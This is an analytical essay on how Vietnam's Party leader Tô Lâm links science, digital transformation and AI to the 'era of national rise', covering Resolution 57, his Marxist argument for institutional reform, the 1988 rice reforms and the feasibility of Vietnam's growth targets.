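# Tô Lâm's case for science, technology and AI as drivers of Vietnam's "era of national rise"

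## Who Tô Lâm is and what he means by the "era of national rise"

Tô Lâm is the General Secretary of the Communist Party of Vietnam, the most powerful person in a one-party state of about 100 million people. Since taking the post in August 2024, he has argued in articles and speeches that Vietnam is entering a new period of its history, the "era of national rise" (*kỷ nguyên vươn mình*), and that science, digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) will drive much of that rise. He makes the case in the language of Marxist theory and links it to target dates for Vietnam to become rich. He also says that the country's own laws and bureaucracy are holding it back.

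### His offices

Tô Lâm was born in Hưng Yên province in 1957, joined the Party in 1981 and holds a doctorate in law, according to the official biography in *President To Lam becomes Vietnam's Party General Secretary*, published by the Embassy of Vietnam in the Philippines. He rose through the police, serving as deputy minister of public security from 2010 to 2016 and minister from 2016 to 2024.

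In May 2024 the National Assembly made him State President, the head of state, a post with much less power than that of Party General Secretary. Daiwa Institute of Research (2024), a Japanese research house, attributed his promotion to the anti-corruption campaign, which had led two presidents, Nguyễn Xuân Phúc and Võ Văn Thưởng, to resign and had earned him the trust of then General Secretary Nguyễn Phú Trọng. Trọng died that summer. The provincial newspaper Báo Trà Vinh (2024) reported that Tô Lâm met the press as the new General Secretary on 3 August 2024. He remained president until October.

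He then led the Party for more than a year without being head of state. He had regained the presidency by June 2026, when Việt Nam News referred to him by both titles in *Top leader urges building a modern army based on science, technology* (2026) on 24 June, and he still held both in September. So he spoke at Columbia University in 2024 as head of state, but gave the two talks that define the era as Party leader only.

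### From speech to policy

In Vietnam, unlike in many countries, a leader's essay on history and technology is often an early draft of policy that officials will have to carry out, rather than commentary. This is because the Politburo (the small body at the top of the Party) issues resolutions that the state then turns into laws and programmes.

On 20 October 2024, Tô Lâm told a national conference of officials that the Politburo would soon study and issue a resolution on digital transformation, and that ministries and provinces should prioritise funding and staff for the work. On 22 December, the Politburo issued Resolution 57, on science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. The first sentence of the resolution, the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Nghị quyết số 57-NQ/TW* (2024), contains his phrase about the new era.

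Legislation comes next. In his talk of 25 November, reprinted on the State Bank of Vietnam's website, he said that the law needs constant improvement to give legal form to the Party's line. His October speech had already described amending several laws through one bill as a fast way to do this. The National Assembly was then considering a bill to change three laws on investment and another to change seven on finance and public assets.

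In the same October speech, Tô Lâm told Party committees at every level to draw up concrete plans straight after the conference, and said that the Central Committee, the Party's wider leadership, would look at measurable results when it next met. The Hanoi city government's *Hanoi commits to advancing Vietnam's new era of development* describes a conference that the city's Party organisation held on 6 December 2024 to study his ideas about the new era. The Party was still using this sequence in 2026. *Top leader highlights strategic role of foreign affairs in new development era*, from Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports a national conference to spread a Politburo resolution of 19 May that year.

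Party theorists worked on the phrase at the same time. A workshop in Hanoi on 15 November 2024 received 51 papers on the "era of national rise". Its chairman, the propaganda official Lại Xuân Môn, said that the Central Committee had already agreed with the General Secretary's idea at its tenth plenum and that the idea belonged in the documents of the 14th Party Congress, according to VnExpress. In January 2026 the phrase appeared in the title of the Communist Party of Vietnam's *Báo cáo chính trị* (2026), the Political Report to that Congress.

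A speech may announce a decision that the leadership has already taken, so the order of dates alone does not prove that Tô Lâm's words caused the policy. He presented the October measures as already agreed by the plenum. The theorists' approval is also weak evidence that the idea is sound. In closing remarks published in *Kỷ nguyên mới, kỷ nguyên vươn mình của dân tộc Việt Nam*, Lại (2024) declared that the General Secretary's orientations rested on firm scientific foundations, but he was speaking for Party bodies about the head of their own Party.

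### Where the phrase came from

Accounts disagree about when Tô Lâm first used the phrase. Vương Trần's *The era of growth for the Vietnamese people after 40 years*, a report for the newspaper Lao Động, dates this to 22 August 2024, less than three weeks after he took office, when he was chairing a committee reviewing forty years of *đổi mới* ("renovation"), the market reforms that the Party began in 1986. *Vietnam enters the era of growth* (2024), from the provincial newspaper Báo Hải Dương, dates it to five days later, at a meeting of the group drafting the Congress documents. The earlier date is probably right, because the English version of Vương Trần's report has "era of growth" and "era of advancement", and Lao Động regularly used "era of growth" for *kỷ nguyên vươn mình* in its other translations. Either way, the phrase began in the preparations for the Congress.

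Tô Lâm repeated the idea in his National Day speech at the start of September. On 23 September he told an audience at Columbia University in New York that Vietnam stood at a new historical starting point, the era of the nation's rise. Hồ Sĩ Quý (2025), in *Về kỷ nguyên phát triển mới*, calls this the first time that the public, at home or abroad, learned of the idea as a statement of political will. The August reports make that doubtful for Vietnam, though it may well be true of foreign listeners. Tô Lâm also addressed the United Nations that week, then went to Cuba, Mongolia, Ireland and France, with a speech at Trinity College Dublin on 2 October.

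Until then, the phrase had been mostly rhetorical. He explained what he meant by it in two talks at the Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics, the Party's school for senior officials. On 31 October he spoke to a class of officials whom the Party was considering for the next Central Committee. On 25 November he made many of the same points to a more senior audience, which included the people drafting the Congress documents and the Politburo members, deputy ministers and provincial leaders who would carry out the idea.

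### What the era is, and when it starts

He began the October talk by defining an "era" as a historical period marked by features or events that strongly affect society, culture, politics or nature. His examples, listed in Báo Hải Dương's *Some basic perceptions about the new era, the era of national growth* (2024), ranged from the Stone Age to the Digital Age.

*Vươn mình* is harder to translate into English. Bùi (2025), in *Sự vươn mình của dân tộc Việt Nam*, cites a dictionary that defines it as moving one's body to rise up, in activity or in struggle. Tô Lâm, whom Bùi quotes in Vietnamese, defines it as a strong and decisive movement in which the nation draws on inner strength and confidence to overcome its challenges and itself.

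The formal definition is more conventional, describing an era of development and wealth under the leadership and rule of the Communist Party. Its goal is a socialist Vietnam that is rich, strong, democratic, fair and civilised and stands beside the world's great powers. The reference to the great powers echoes a letter Hồ Chí Minh wrote in the 1940s. Every citizen is to have a comfortable life and receive "support to develop and get rich" (Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics, *Party chief clarifies major issues on new era of nation*, 2024).

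The era begins with the 14th Party Congress, which met from 19 to 23 January 2026. In an interview for the lunar new year of 2025, published on the site of the friendship organisation VUFO, Tô Lâm described it as the third of three eras under the Party. The first (1930–1975) covered the struggle for independence and the building of socialism, and the second (1975–2025) covered reunification and reform. Lại had given the same periods and dates at the November workshop. A few weeks before the workshop, Báo Hải Dương had started the first era in 1945 and the second with the reforms of 1986, so the periods were evidently not yet fixed.

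Historians usually name an era after it has begun, but Tô Lâm announced the "era of national rise" well over a year in advance. He tied its start to the Party's calendar rather than to any economic or technological event. Hồ, who sits on the Party's Central Theoretical Council and is plainly sympathetic, concedes that nobody should expect the term to have the strict logic of an academic concept. He calls it figurative and compares it to the "take-off phase" of the newly industrialised Asian economies.

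What can be checked are the goals. The top priority of the era, in both academy talks, is to meet two targets that fall on centenaries:

- by 2030, a hundred years after the founding of the Party, Vietnam is to be a developing country with modern industry and upper-middle income;
- by 2045, a hundred years after the founding of the state, it is to be a developed socialist country with high income.

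The 13th Congress had already adopted these goals in 2021, under Trọng. Tô Lâm added the name "era of national rise" and a sense of urgency. He describes the years to 2030 as the decisive period in which a new world order will take shape, and as the "sprint phase" of the Vietnamese revolution, as translated in state broadcaster VOV's *Slow transformation means falling behind the world, says Party leader To Lam* (2024).

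Tô Lâm thinks the targets are within reach because of Vietnam's record over the past forty years. The country has gone from poverty and embargo to being one of the world's forty largest economies and twenty largest trading nations. He also says that the economy in 2023 was 96 times its size in 1986. Real growth was large but much smaller than that, since a 96-fold rise would have required about 13 per cent growth a year, more than Vietnam achieved in any single year of the period. The figure must be based on current prices or exchange rates rather than the volume of goods and services.

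### What the October talk says about AI

Tô Lâm's talk of 31 October included only one sentence on AI, which the Bà Rịa-Vũng Tàu provincial government quoted and he used again on 25 November. In it, he said that the Fourth Industrial Revolution (the usual name in Vietnam for the current wave of digital technologies), especially AI and digital technology, gives developing and underdeveloped countries an opportunity to get ahead and develop by leaps.

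In the surrounding passage of the November version, Tô Lâm says that global changes bring both opportunities and difficulties, and that the difficulties outweigh the opportunities. Opportunities may still appear amid sudden shifts, he says, and the problem is how to seize them. He gives AI as an example. He is therefore claiming that poorer countries *can* leap ahead, which is weaker than predicting that Vietnam will.

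Why should a latecomer gain more from AI than the countries that build it? In October Tô Lâm argued from history that countries that developed successfully did so by applying science and technology. Even if that is true, it doesn't show how many countries tried the same thing and failed. Hồ describes some that fell short of expectations. In the 1990s Vietnam hoped to become an industrial country soon, and observers expected several of its neighbours to be the next newly industrialised economies. Growth then slowed after the Asian financial crisis, and few middle-income countries have moved beyond middle income since. Lại's list of Vietnam's strengths includes the advantages of coming late, such as taking short cuts and avoiding other people's mistakes. Those advantages are real, but they would apply to steel or shipbuilding as much as to AI. Tô Lâm gives a reason specific to digital technology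 in his September 2024 article on digital transformation.

Digital transformation is one of seven strategic directions he set out for the era in the talks. The others are the Party's methods of leadership, the Party's role in the legal system, a leaner state apparatus, the fight against waste, the choice of officials, and the economy (where science and technology come up again as the main driver of growth). For digital transformation, he asked for a legal framework, linked national databases on population, land and business, and a mass campaign to teach digital skills. He wanted Vietnam to rank among the world's top 50 countries, and third in Southeast Asia, for e-government and the digital economy by 2030.

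### The texts and their translations

Most of these speeches are available through state media. The state news agency writes a report, and ministries, banks and provinces reprint it, often without the full speech, so it can be hard to tell Tô Lâm's words from a summary of them. The Bà Rịa-Vũng Tàu page, for example, opens with his sentence on AI and then continues into a long essay by someone else about AI as a "partner" in production.

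English translations of *kỷ nguyên vươn mình* vary widely. Besides "era of growth", they include "era of self-improvement" in Báo Hải Dương, "national rejuvenation" in VOV, and "national ascendance" in SGGP's *Strategic orientations, vision for Vietnam to enter new era of ascendance*. "Rejuvenation" is the most misleading, since it is the standard English for Xi Jinping's slogan about China and suggests a return to former greatness that the Vietnamese does not imply. There are also small factual slips. The academy's English report of the October talk measures the 96-fold growth from 1996, but the Vietnamese text of Tô Lâm's new-year interview has 1986.

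These are the main texts, with the dates to early 2025 largely from Hồ's chronology:

- 22 August 2024: remarks to the committee reviewing forty years of reform, probably the first use of the phrase.
- September 2024: article on digital transformation and the Marxist theory of production.
- 23 September 2024: speech at Columbia University.
- 20 October 2024: speech promising a Politburo resolution on digital transformation.
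- 21 October 2024: speech to the National Assembly on institutions as the worst bottleneck.
- 31 October 2024: first academy talk, which defines the era.
- 25 November 2024: second academy talk, to the senior leadership.
- 22 December 2024: Resolution 57 of the Politburo.
- 30 December 2024: speech to intellectuals and scientists, with targets for AI research.
- 13 January 2025: speech to the national conference on carrying out Resolution 57.
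- 15 January 2025: speech to digital technology companies on their weaknesses.
- Lunar new year 2025: interview setting out the three eras.
- 19–23 January 2026: the 14th Party Congress, with its Political Report and resolution.
- Early 2026: his article on the outcome of the Congress, To, in *Moving forward victory is certain*.
- 14 September 2026: speech on turning national aspirations into results, in Việt Nam News' *Grand aspirations must be realised through sound vision, well-grounded decisions, responsible action* (2026).

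## Why he says institutions must change before AI can pay off

Tô Lâm set out the theory behind his case in an article for National Day, 2 September 2024, which the state news agency published in full English translation as To's *Party General Secretary, President writes about role of digital transformation*. He claims that Vietnam will not get the full benefit of digital technology until it changes its laws, procedures and bureaucracy. He writes mainly about the state and says little about what AI can do.

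The article also suggests why a latecomer might gain more from digital technology than from steel or shipbuilding. Tô Lâm thinks digital technology is creating a new mode of production, not just a new industry. Even rich countries would then have to reorganise, and the countries that did so fastest could gain ground. He only implies the last point, and he doesn't consider that the fastest might be the rich countries.

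### The argument from Marx

Marx used the term *productive forces* for the labour, tools and knowledge a society uses to produce things, and *production relations* for the arrangements under which it produces them (who owns, who manages, who gets what). Together they make up a *mode of production*, such as feudalism or capitalism, which supports a "superstructure" of law, politics and ideas. Marx argued that the productive forces grow until the relations that once helped them grow start to hold them back as "fetters", and a revolution follows.

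Tô Lâm's version goes like this:

1. Productive forces decide how production relations develop, so a country must keep adjusting the relations to match.
2. AI, big data, cloud computing and connected devices are becoming essential tools in many industries, so the forces are now advancing fast.
3. Vietnam's production relations have not kept up.
4. Relations that fall behind hold back the whole mode of production, and with it the country.
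5. The state must therefore reform them, through what he calls a digital transformation revolution.

He supports the third step with a frank list of complaints about his own state. Laws overlap, and carrying them out "remains a weak link". Ministries keep work that local governments should do, so localities have to ask for favours, which invites corruption. Procedures pass through too many offices. The databases of different ministries do not connect properly, and few people use the online public services, many of which are poor.

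Nearly all of these are faults of law and administration. Marx would have put them in the superstructure, since production relations are above all a matter of ownership. Tô Lâm writes that changes in production relations will affect the superstructure, which suggests starting with ownership, but most of his remedies start with statutes and ministries. His practical argument, that new technology needs new rules and the Vietnamese state is slow to make them, doesn't depend on the Marxist vocabulary. The vocabulary probably adds legitimacy, because it lets him present a shake-up of the state as a continuation of Party doctrine. He also gives the ruling party the task of reforming production relations in good time, whereas Marx expected a rising class to overthrow them.

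His account of the crisis that led to the 1986 reforms shows another difficulty with the theory. He attributes part of the crisis to a mismatch between the relations of production and the productive forces, and adds that the relations can hold production back by running too far *ahead* of the forces as well as by lagging behind. This is the Party's established way of admitting that it collectivised too much, too soon. But if a mismatch in either direction can cause failure, the theory can explain any failure afterwards and gives little guidance beforehand. For example, it can't settle whether Vietnam's rules on data should be more collective or more private.

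### The digital mode of production

Tô Lâm expects a new economy that he calls the "digital mode of production" (*phương thức sản xuất số*). In it, he says, people and AI work in "harmonious combination", and data becomes a resource and an important means of production, as land was for farming and machinery for industry. He also expects production relations to change profoundly, especially the ownership and distribution of the digital means of production.

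Tô Lâm does not say what form the new ownership will take. The omission matters because, in Marxist theory, modes of production differ mainly in ownership. The trip records of a ride-hailing company, for example, could belong to the company, to the drivers and passengers, or to the state, and each choice would produce a different economy and make different people rich. In a supportive commentary in the newspaper Lao Động, *From digital transformation to "digital production methods"*, Vân Hà welcomes the recognition of data as a means of production and observes that it requires changes in ownership and distribution, but does not say what those changes should be.

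Vân Hà takes the "harmonious combination" to mean that humans own and manage the technology and the technology serves them. This is a hope about AI rather than a finding, and it is hard to reconcile with Tô Lâm's later writing. In his 2025 article *Học tập suốt đời* ("Lifelong learning"), he says, without giving a source, that technology will replace 65 per cent of today's jobs in the coming years. The number may be a garbled form of a different claim, often repeated but poorly sourced, that 65 per cent of children starting school will end up in jobs that do not exist yet. If he is even half right, though, AI in the new mode of production will replace a great deal of labour as well as joining it, and the question of who owns the AI becomes more pressing.

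### The four tasks

The September article ends with four tasks for Party committees, government, businesses and the public.

The first change Tô Lâm calls for is to complete the legal system. He wants laws for the digital economy, protection for intellectual property, and regular amendment of outdated rules, so that the law makes room for AI and new business models while still protecting national security.

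The second is to mobilise resources, including households' land and savings, domestic and foreign investment, and talented people in Vietnam and abroad. He calls human resources the decisive factor and lists training for high-tech work among the significant challenges.

The third task is to make the state leaner. Tô Lâm asks for fewer intermediate levels, ministries that each cover several fields, and more power for local governments, with closer inspection of how they use it. He cites the e-government ranking, which he later repeated at the Party academy, as part of this task.

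The fourth is digital transformation, which he ties to security. It involves online public services, linked national databases, and citizens with the skills to use them.

Ownership of data, the most distinctive part of the theory, does not appear among the tasks.

### The rice example

Tô Lâm's main evidence that changing production relations can transform an economy is Resolution 10, which the Politburo issued on 5 April 1988. It recognised the farming household as an independent economic unit and gave farmers long-term rights to use land that collectives had largely controlled until then. Within a year, he writes, Vietnam, long short of food, had harvested 21.5 million tonnes of paddy (unhusked rice) and begun exporting rice, selling 1.2 million tonnes abroad.

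The recovery was real, but these numbers overstate it. Vietnam's official statistics put the 1989 rice harvest at about 19 million tonnes. The figure of 21.5 million matches the total for all staple crops, with maize, cassava and sweet potatoes converted into their rice equivalent. The starting point was also low. The harvest had fallen to about 15 million tonnes in 1987, and parts of the north went hungry early in 1988, though output had already recovered to about 17 million tonnes that year. 1989 was the first time the reunified socialist state exported rice on this scale, but Saigon had shipped more than a million tonnes in good years under French rule.

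Resolution 10 was one of several changes that may have contributed to the recovery. From 1981 the Party had let collectives contract plots out to households, which raised output for some years before the effect faded. In 1987 the government began to remove the checkpoints that stopped rice from moving between provinces. In 1989 it freed most prices and devalued the currency to near its black-market rate, which made it worthwhile to grow rice for sale and export. Much of the surplus came from the Mekong Delta, where collective farming had never been firmly established and farmers were moving to high-yielding varieties and a second crop each year.

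In *Productivity, Net Returns, and Efficiency* (2012), the economist Tom Kompas and colleagues found that productivity in Vietnam's two main rice deltas rose considerably in the early years of reform. They credit both land reform and market reform, which seems fair. Farmers had reason to work harder once they had secure rights to land, and to sell once prices were free, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects using annual harvest figures. Tô Lâm is right that institutions mattered a great deal, but the rise in productivity was not due to one resolution alone.

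The political scientist Benedict Kerkvliet's account differs more sharply from Tô Lâm's. In *The Power of Everyday Politics* (2005), Kerkvliet argues that villagers in the north had undermined collective farming for years by neglecting collective work and putting their effort into their own plots. By the 1980s the Party was largely legalizing what farmers were already doing. On this account, farmers started the new production relations, and the leadership contributed by no longer resisting them.

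The analogy with AI is weaker still. In 1988 the state only had to stop interfering, because the farmers already had the land, labour and skill, and results came within a season or two. A Vietnamese company that wants to build AI needs chips, electricity, engineers, data and a lot of money, and repealing a bad regulation supplies none of them. Under Tô Lâm's own theory, the two cases are also opposites. Collective farming had pushed the relations of production ahead of the productive forces, so the state had to retreat. With AI, he says the relations have fallen behind, and he wants the state to build new ones.

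The comparison with farm reform partly holds. If firms do not know whether they may use a set of data, or officials are afraid to approve a trial, clearer rules could release effort that is being held back, as they did on the farms. This supports legal reform, but it is no reason to expect gains like those of 1989.

Vân Hà reports that experts and researchers were looking forward to a new Politburo resolution that would be the "Resolution 10" of digital transformation. Resolution 57 followed in December 2024. Vân Hà also mentions two earlier Politburo resolutions with related aims, one on information technology in 2014 and one on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in 2019. Neither had fixed the problems Tô Lâm was complaining about in 2024, so a resolution alone is evidently not enough.

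### The bottleneck of bottlenecks

On 21 October 2024, Tô Lâm told the National Assembly that Vietnam had three great bottlenecks: institutions, infrastructure and people. He said institutions were the worst of these, "the bottleneck of bottlenecks" (*điểm nghẽn của điểm nghẽn*). He criticised the quality of the laws and the way officials carried them out, and told legislators to stop banning whatever they could not manage.

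The Party had already named institutions, infrastructure and human resources as its three "strategic breakthroughs" at the 11th Congress in 2011. What was new was ranking institutions first. A sensible argument for this is that bad rules delay power stations and deter skilled people, so fixing the rules helps with the other two areas. But such a ranking is hard to prove, and what Tô Lâm wrote about human resources in his September article could support a different one. For AI in particular, a shortage of engineers or electricity might well limit progress before the law does.

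The leadership helped cause one of the institutional problems. The anti-corruption campaign that had helped bring Tô Lâm to power also made many officials afraid to sign anything, in case an approval later became evidence against them. Investors and provincial governments complained for years about stalled projects. Better-drafted laws help only a little if the officials who apply them prefer to delay decisions.

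### Fewer layers, shared data and officials who study

The most visible consequence came on 1 July 2025, when Vietnam abolished its districts, the middle tier of local government, leaving only provinces and communes. It had just merged 63 provinces and cities into 34 and about 10,000 communes into 3,321.

Tô Lâm spoke about the change the next day at a conference of the committee that oversees Resolution 57. According to *Science, technology, innovation, and digital transformation key to administrative reform* (2025), an account on the Hanoi city government's website, he argued that the two-tier system could not work without digital transformation because provincial leaders would have to manage hundreds of communes directly. (The average is just under one hundred per province.) He said data systems would have to act as the "central nervous system" between the tiers and give early warning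 of problems. Otherwise, information would get stuck on its way up and services would suffer.

He therefore told agencies to connect their databases and reuse information they already held, to cut procedures. The Ministry of Public Security, which he used to run, was to propose how to manage national data. Ministries were to issue the detailed regulations without which new laws have little effect, and to clear legal bottlenecks within the year.

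This reverses the 2024 argument that the state had to reform so that technology could bring benefits. Now technology has to work for the state's reform to succeed. The two claims are compatible, since each change can help the other, but together they make failure more serious. Vietnam abolished the districts before completing the systems meant to replace their work, and if the databases fail to connect, citizens lose the old office without getting the new service. Tô Lâm seems to have seen this danger. He told the conference that the problems went beyond missed deadlines to leadership thinking, coordination, resource allocation and political commitment.

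In "Lifelong learning", Tô Lâm also complains that some officials study only for the certificates they need for promotion, and that others have stopped learning and become backward and conservative. He wants every official and Party member to join a "digital learning" movement and improve their knowledge of science and technology. Party committees are to link learning to assessment and rewards, and the Party and state will soon revise how they evaluate and screen officials. Ambitious officials would therefore be wise to show digital skill, though the article does not make it a formal test.

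Tô Lâm also addresses the fear of signing. He promises to protect officials who are ready to "jump the fence" (*vượt rào*) for the common good, a phrase that recalls the local rule-breaking that preceded the reforms of 1986. He wants a policy that exempts officials from liability if an approved pilot scheme they run falls short or causes losses for objective reasons. This is his most direct remedy for the paralysis, and it fits Kerkvliet's findings on how the farm reforms came about. How well it would protect officials depends on who decides whether the reasons were objective.

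### October and November 2026

Two years after the National Assembly speech, much of the legal and administrative programme was in place. Yet on 1 July 2026 Tô Lâm still admitted to bottlenecks. On 16 October he addressed a national conference on the decisions of the Central Committee's latest plenum. According to Viet Nam News' *Right policies must be translated into tangible development capacity* (2026), he told every Party committee and member to examine seriously why sound policies had not become timely action, why resources remained underused and why people had not fully met their responsibilities.

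He stressed personnel changes as the remedy. When work stagnates, he said, the Party must look at how the work is led and at the official in charge (Mai Hà, *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước nêu yêu cầu bố trí*, Thanh Niên, 2026). It should consider replacing officials who are not up to the job without waiting for them to commit a disciplinary offence, though moving them is no substitute for punishing actual violations (VnExpress, *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước*, 2026).

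In 2024 Tô Lâm treated the rules as the worst problem and poor implementation as one weakness among several. By late 2026 he considered the rules largely "sound" and focused on why implementation fell short. This shift may reflect progress on the rules. It is also convenient, since a leader who starts by assuming that policies are sound will tend to find fault at lower levels. He did leave some room for other causes, and Viet Nam News lists the quality of policy advice and the Party's own leadership methods among the things to correct.

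The new threat to officials whose departments stand still may also conflict with the 2025 promise to protect those who try something and fail. Together they give officials a good incentive if superiors can tell bad luck from bad work. If superiors can't, officials are safer choosing projects that are sure to show a result, which AI experiments seldom are.

A month later, on 18 November, he spoke to investors in Shenzhen at the CEO summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific economies. The summit drew nearly 2,000 delegates, with 115 of the world's 500 largest companies by revenue represented (Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước Tô Lâm dự Hội nghị* (2026)). He presented forty years of reform as proof that renewal creates the drive to develop and that opening up brings opportunities. Xinhua's *Vietnamese leader calls for joint efforts to advance Free Trade Area* (2026) reports that he named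 the rapid spread of AI as one of three shifts shaping future development, along with overlapping crises and the exhaustion of old growth models. He proposed APEC as a testing ground for AI and for ways of governing it.

The speech also paired technology with institutions, but more optimistically. Science, technology and digital transformation are to drive growth, and reform is to release the resources for it. He invited foreign companies to work with Vietnam on AI and semiconductors and to set up research centres there, since he wanted shared knowledge and technology as well as capital (Báo Ảnh Việt Nam's *ベトナムの新時代の発展モデル APECの優先課題と合致* (2026)). Press accounts of the speech do not mention the slow implementation that had worried him in October. The omission is unsurprising in a pitch to investors, but slow implementation would still matter to one deciding where to put a laboratory.

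### The institution he leaves alone

Tô Lâm's list of institutions to reform leaves out the most important one, the Party's monopoly on power. Vietnam has no opposition parties, no independent press and no courts that can overrule the Party. His third task keeps "Party leadership" as a fixed principle. On 16 October he described the Party as accountable to the people for its policies and their outcomes, but voters cannot remove it. In *Why Nations Fail* (2012), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue more generally that economic institutions depend on political ones. They say that countries where a narrow group holds power can grow for a time by catching up, but eventually stifle innovation because new technology creates rivals whom the rulers cannot tolerate.

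Those who see real change in Vietnam can point to Tô Lâm's removal of an entire tier of government within a year of taking office, at the expense of many officials whose support he might have wanted. Trọng's leadership had called for a slimmer state in 2017 but achieved modest results. Tô Lâm's favourite example, the reforms of the late 1980s, also helps his case, because they worked while leaving one-party rule unchanged. The same was true of the growth of Shenzhen, which he praised in his APEC speech, and China has since become one of the two leading powers in AI under a communist party.

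Nobody outside the Party can reliably check whether the reforms are working. This objection holds even though China's record is a serious problem for the broader claim that one-party states cannot innovate. Abolishing districts shows that the leadership can reorganise the state, but not that permits now take less time or that start-ups can get the data they need. Under the July 2025 instructions, ministries report monthly to the committee that set their tasks, and an official who might lose his post over stagnation has a strong incentive to report progress. Outside checks mattered less in 1989, because anyone could see rice in the markets. The benefits of a linked database or an AI programme are much harder to see, and the officials who measure them answer to the leaders who promised them.

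## How growth targets turned AI into a task for officials

In January 2025 the Central Committee called for the economy to grow by at least 8 per cent that year and at double-digit rates from 2026. Two months earlier, the National Assembly had set a target of 6.5–7 per cent. Vietnam had averaged about 5.9 per cent a year from 2011 to 2020, according to the Communist Party of Vietnam's draft report for its 13th Congress. Tô Lâm expects science and technology to supply much of the extra growth, and he has made officials answerable for it.

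### Why he ties growth to technology

Tô Lâm's argument starts from the "middle-income trap". A poor country can grow quickly by offering cheap labour, but as wages rise it may lose factories to poorer countries before its own companies can compete with companies from rich countries. Việt Nam Hội nhập (2026) reports economists' fears that Vietnam is close to this point, as the advantages of cheap labour fade and productivity still grows slowly.

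On 13 January 2025, Tô Lâm told a national conference that Vietnam could meet its goals for 2030 and 2045 only by making science, technology, innovation and digital transformation its core drivers, DTiNews reported. He added that these were tools rather than ends, according to VietNamNet's *General Secretary outlines roadmap for breakthroughs in science and technology*.

A year later the 14th Congress adopted this as Vietnam's new growth model. Its resolution, translated in VnEconomy's *Full resolution of 14th National Party Congress* (2026), lists the same four things as the main driving forces. It targets growth of at least 10 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030 and GDP per person of about $8,500 by 2030.

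### Resolution 57 in numbers

The Politburo had already set detailed targets for technology in Resolution 57, which Tô Lâm signed on 22 December 2024. The targets in the table come from the translation in VnEconomy's *Politburo's Resolution on science and technology, innovation, and digital transformation* (2024). Most of the starting points come from the Party's Congress reports and from Việt Nam News' *Party chief urges a 3% budget allocation for science and technology* (2025).

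| Measure | Target for 2030 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Digital economy | at least 30% of GDP | 18.3% (2024) |
| Growth due to total factor productivity | over 55% | about 47% (2021–2025) |
| High-tech goods | at least 50% of exports | about 50% (2020) |
| Research and development | 2% of GDP | about 0.4% (early 2020s) |
| UN e-government ranking | top 50 | 71st (2024) |
| AI research and development | top 3 in Southeast Asia | none given |

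Total factor productivity is the part of growth that does not come from adding workers or capital, so it roughly measures improvements in technology and organisation. By 2045, Vietnam aims to have a digital economy worth half of GDP and to rank among the world's top 30 countries for innovation and digital transformation.

These targets vary widely in difficulty. Vietnam had met, or nearly met, the high-tech export target four years before the Politburo set it. The research target would require spending to rise about eightfold in real terms if the economy also grew as planned. The state is to give at least 3 per cent of its budget to science, innovation and digital transformation, but that is only about 0.6 or 0.7 per cent of GDP, and not all of it is for research. Companies would have to provide most of the remaining research spending.

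Resolution 57 also requires every agency and locality to include these tasks in its annual work plan, and makes the results a basis for judging its performance each year. Tô Lâm took charge of the steering committee and had chaired two of its meetings by early March 2025, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam prioritises tech and innovation for growth* (2025).

At the January conference he asked that work on 27 laws and 19 decrees keep to a 2025 timetable. He also wanted the state to accept delays and risks in research, but to penalise delays in carrying out the resolution and immediately replace ineffective leaders.

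He was also impatient with legislators. VnExpress' *Khoa học mà đấu thầu giá rẻ* (2025) reports that on 15 February he told them the resolution would sit idle until at least mid-year if they waited to amend the relevant laws. Four days later the National Assembly passed a resolution piloting special rules for science and technology, which the Hanoi government portal's *Vietnamese Gov't pushes for digitalization* identifies as Resolution 193.

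### "Self-delusion" about exports

Tô Lâm gave his most critical speech on technology on 15 January 2025, at an annual forum for digital technology companies. An English report in Thời báo Tài chính Việt Nam, *Digital transformation-urgent requirement for Viet Nam to narrow development gap*, covers his praise and his list of tasks but omits nearly all the criticism, which appears in the full text, Tô's *Doanh nghiệp công nghệ số Việt Nam hãy biến khát vọng* (2025). The report's photo caption gives the year as 2024, but he discusses Resolution 57 and the industry's 2024 revenue, which points to 2025.

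Officials had told Tô Lâm that Vietnam was the world's second-largest exporter of smartphones and ranked in the top eight for several other kinds of electronics and software work. He asked how much of the value Vietnam had contributed. If other people supply the design, cloth, dye, thread and buttons of a shirt, he said, Vietnam is left with only the wages and the pollution. He wondered aloud whether the industry's leaders were deluding themselves.

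Tô Lâm said foreign-invested companies accounted for all of Vietnam's exports of phones and phone components, but imported 89 per cent of the components by value. In the two provinces he discussed, only 17 of Samsung's 236 direct suppliers were Vietnamese. Domestic firms mostly provided security guards, canteen meals and waste disposal. He said that only about 5 per cent of foreign-invested firms used high technology, and that Vietnam must not become the world's assembly shop and technological rubbish dump.

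This criticism also applies to Resolution 57, which was then three weeks old. A phone that Samsung assembles from imported parts counts in full towards the resolution's high-tech export target. Tô Lâm asked instead for reports on the percentage of value that Vietnamese technology adds, which would be a much better measure.

Yet he ended by telling his South Korean guests that a latecomer had the right to take short cuts. Vietnam had been late to industry and information technology, he said, so it wanted to lead in AI. His own figures show the risk. Vietnam took a short cut into electronics by inviting in foreign manufacturers, and after more than fifteen years of Samsung's investment its own companies had learned little. The same could happen with AI if Vietnamese firms mainly resell foreign models.

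### Does Vietnam need double-digit growth?

Output doubles in about 12 years at 5.8 per cent annual growth, roughly Vietnam's pace in the 2010s, and in about 7 years at 10 per cent. Over the twenty years to 2045, the economy would roughly triple at the slower rate and grow almost sevenfold at the faster one.

Becoming a high-income country by 2045 requires growth much closer to the slower rate. In mid-2025 the World Bank set the high-income threshold at just under $14,000 of national income per person. National income excludes the profits that foreign companies earn in Vietnam, so it is lower than the GDP per person of $5,026 given in the Political Report. If Vietnam's national income per person was $4,650 in 2025, it would have to triple in twenty years, which takes growth of about 5.6 per cent a year. Adding half a point for population growth, the whole economy would need to grow by about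 6.2 per cent a year.

Vietnam averaged that rate from 2021 to 2025, including the pandemic, according to the Communist Party of Vietnam's Political Report. The calculation assumes that the threshold rises only with inflation, that national income grows as fast as output, and that the exchange rate moves in line with prices. If the currency strengthened in real terms, as often happens in fast-growing countries, Vietnam would need less growth to reach the threshold.

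The 2045 goal doesn't require double-digit growth. At a steady 10 per cent, Vietnam would cross today's high-income threshold in about 2037 and have twice that income by 2045.

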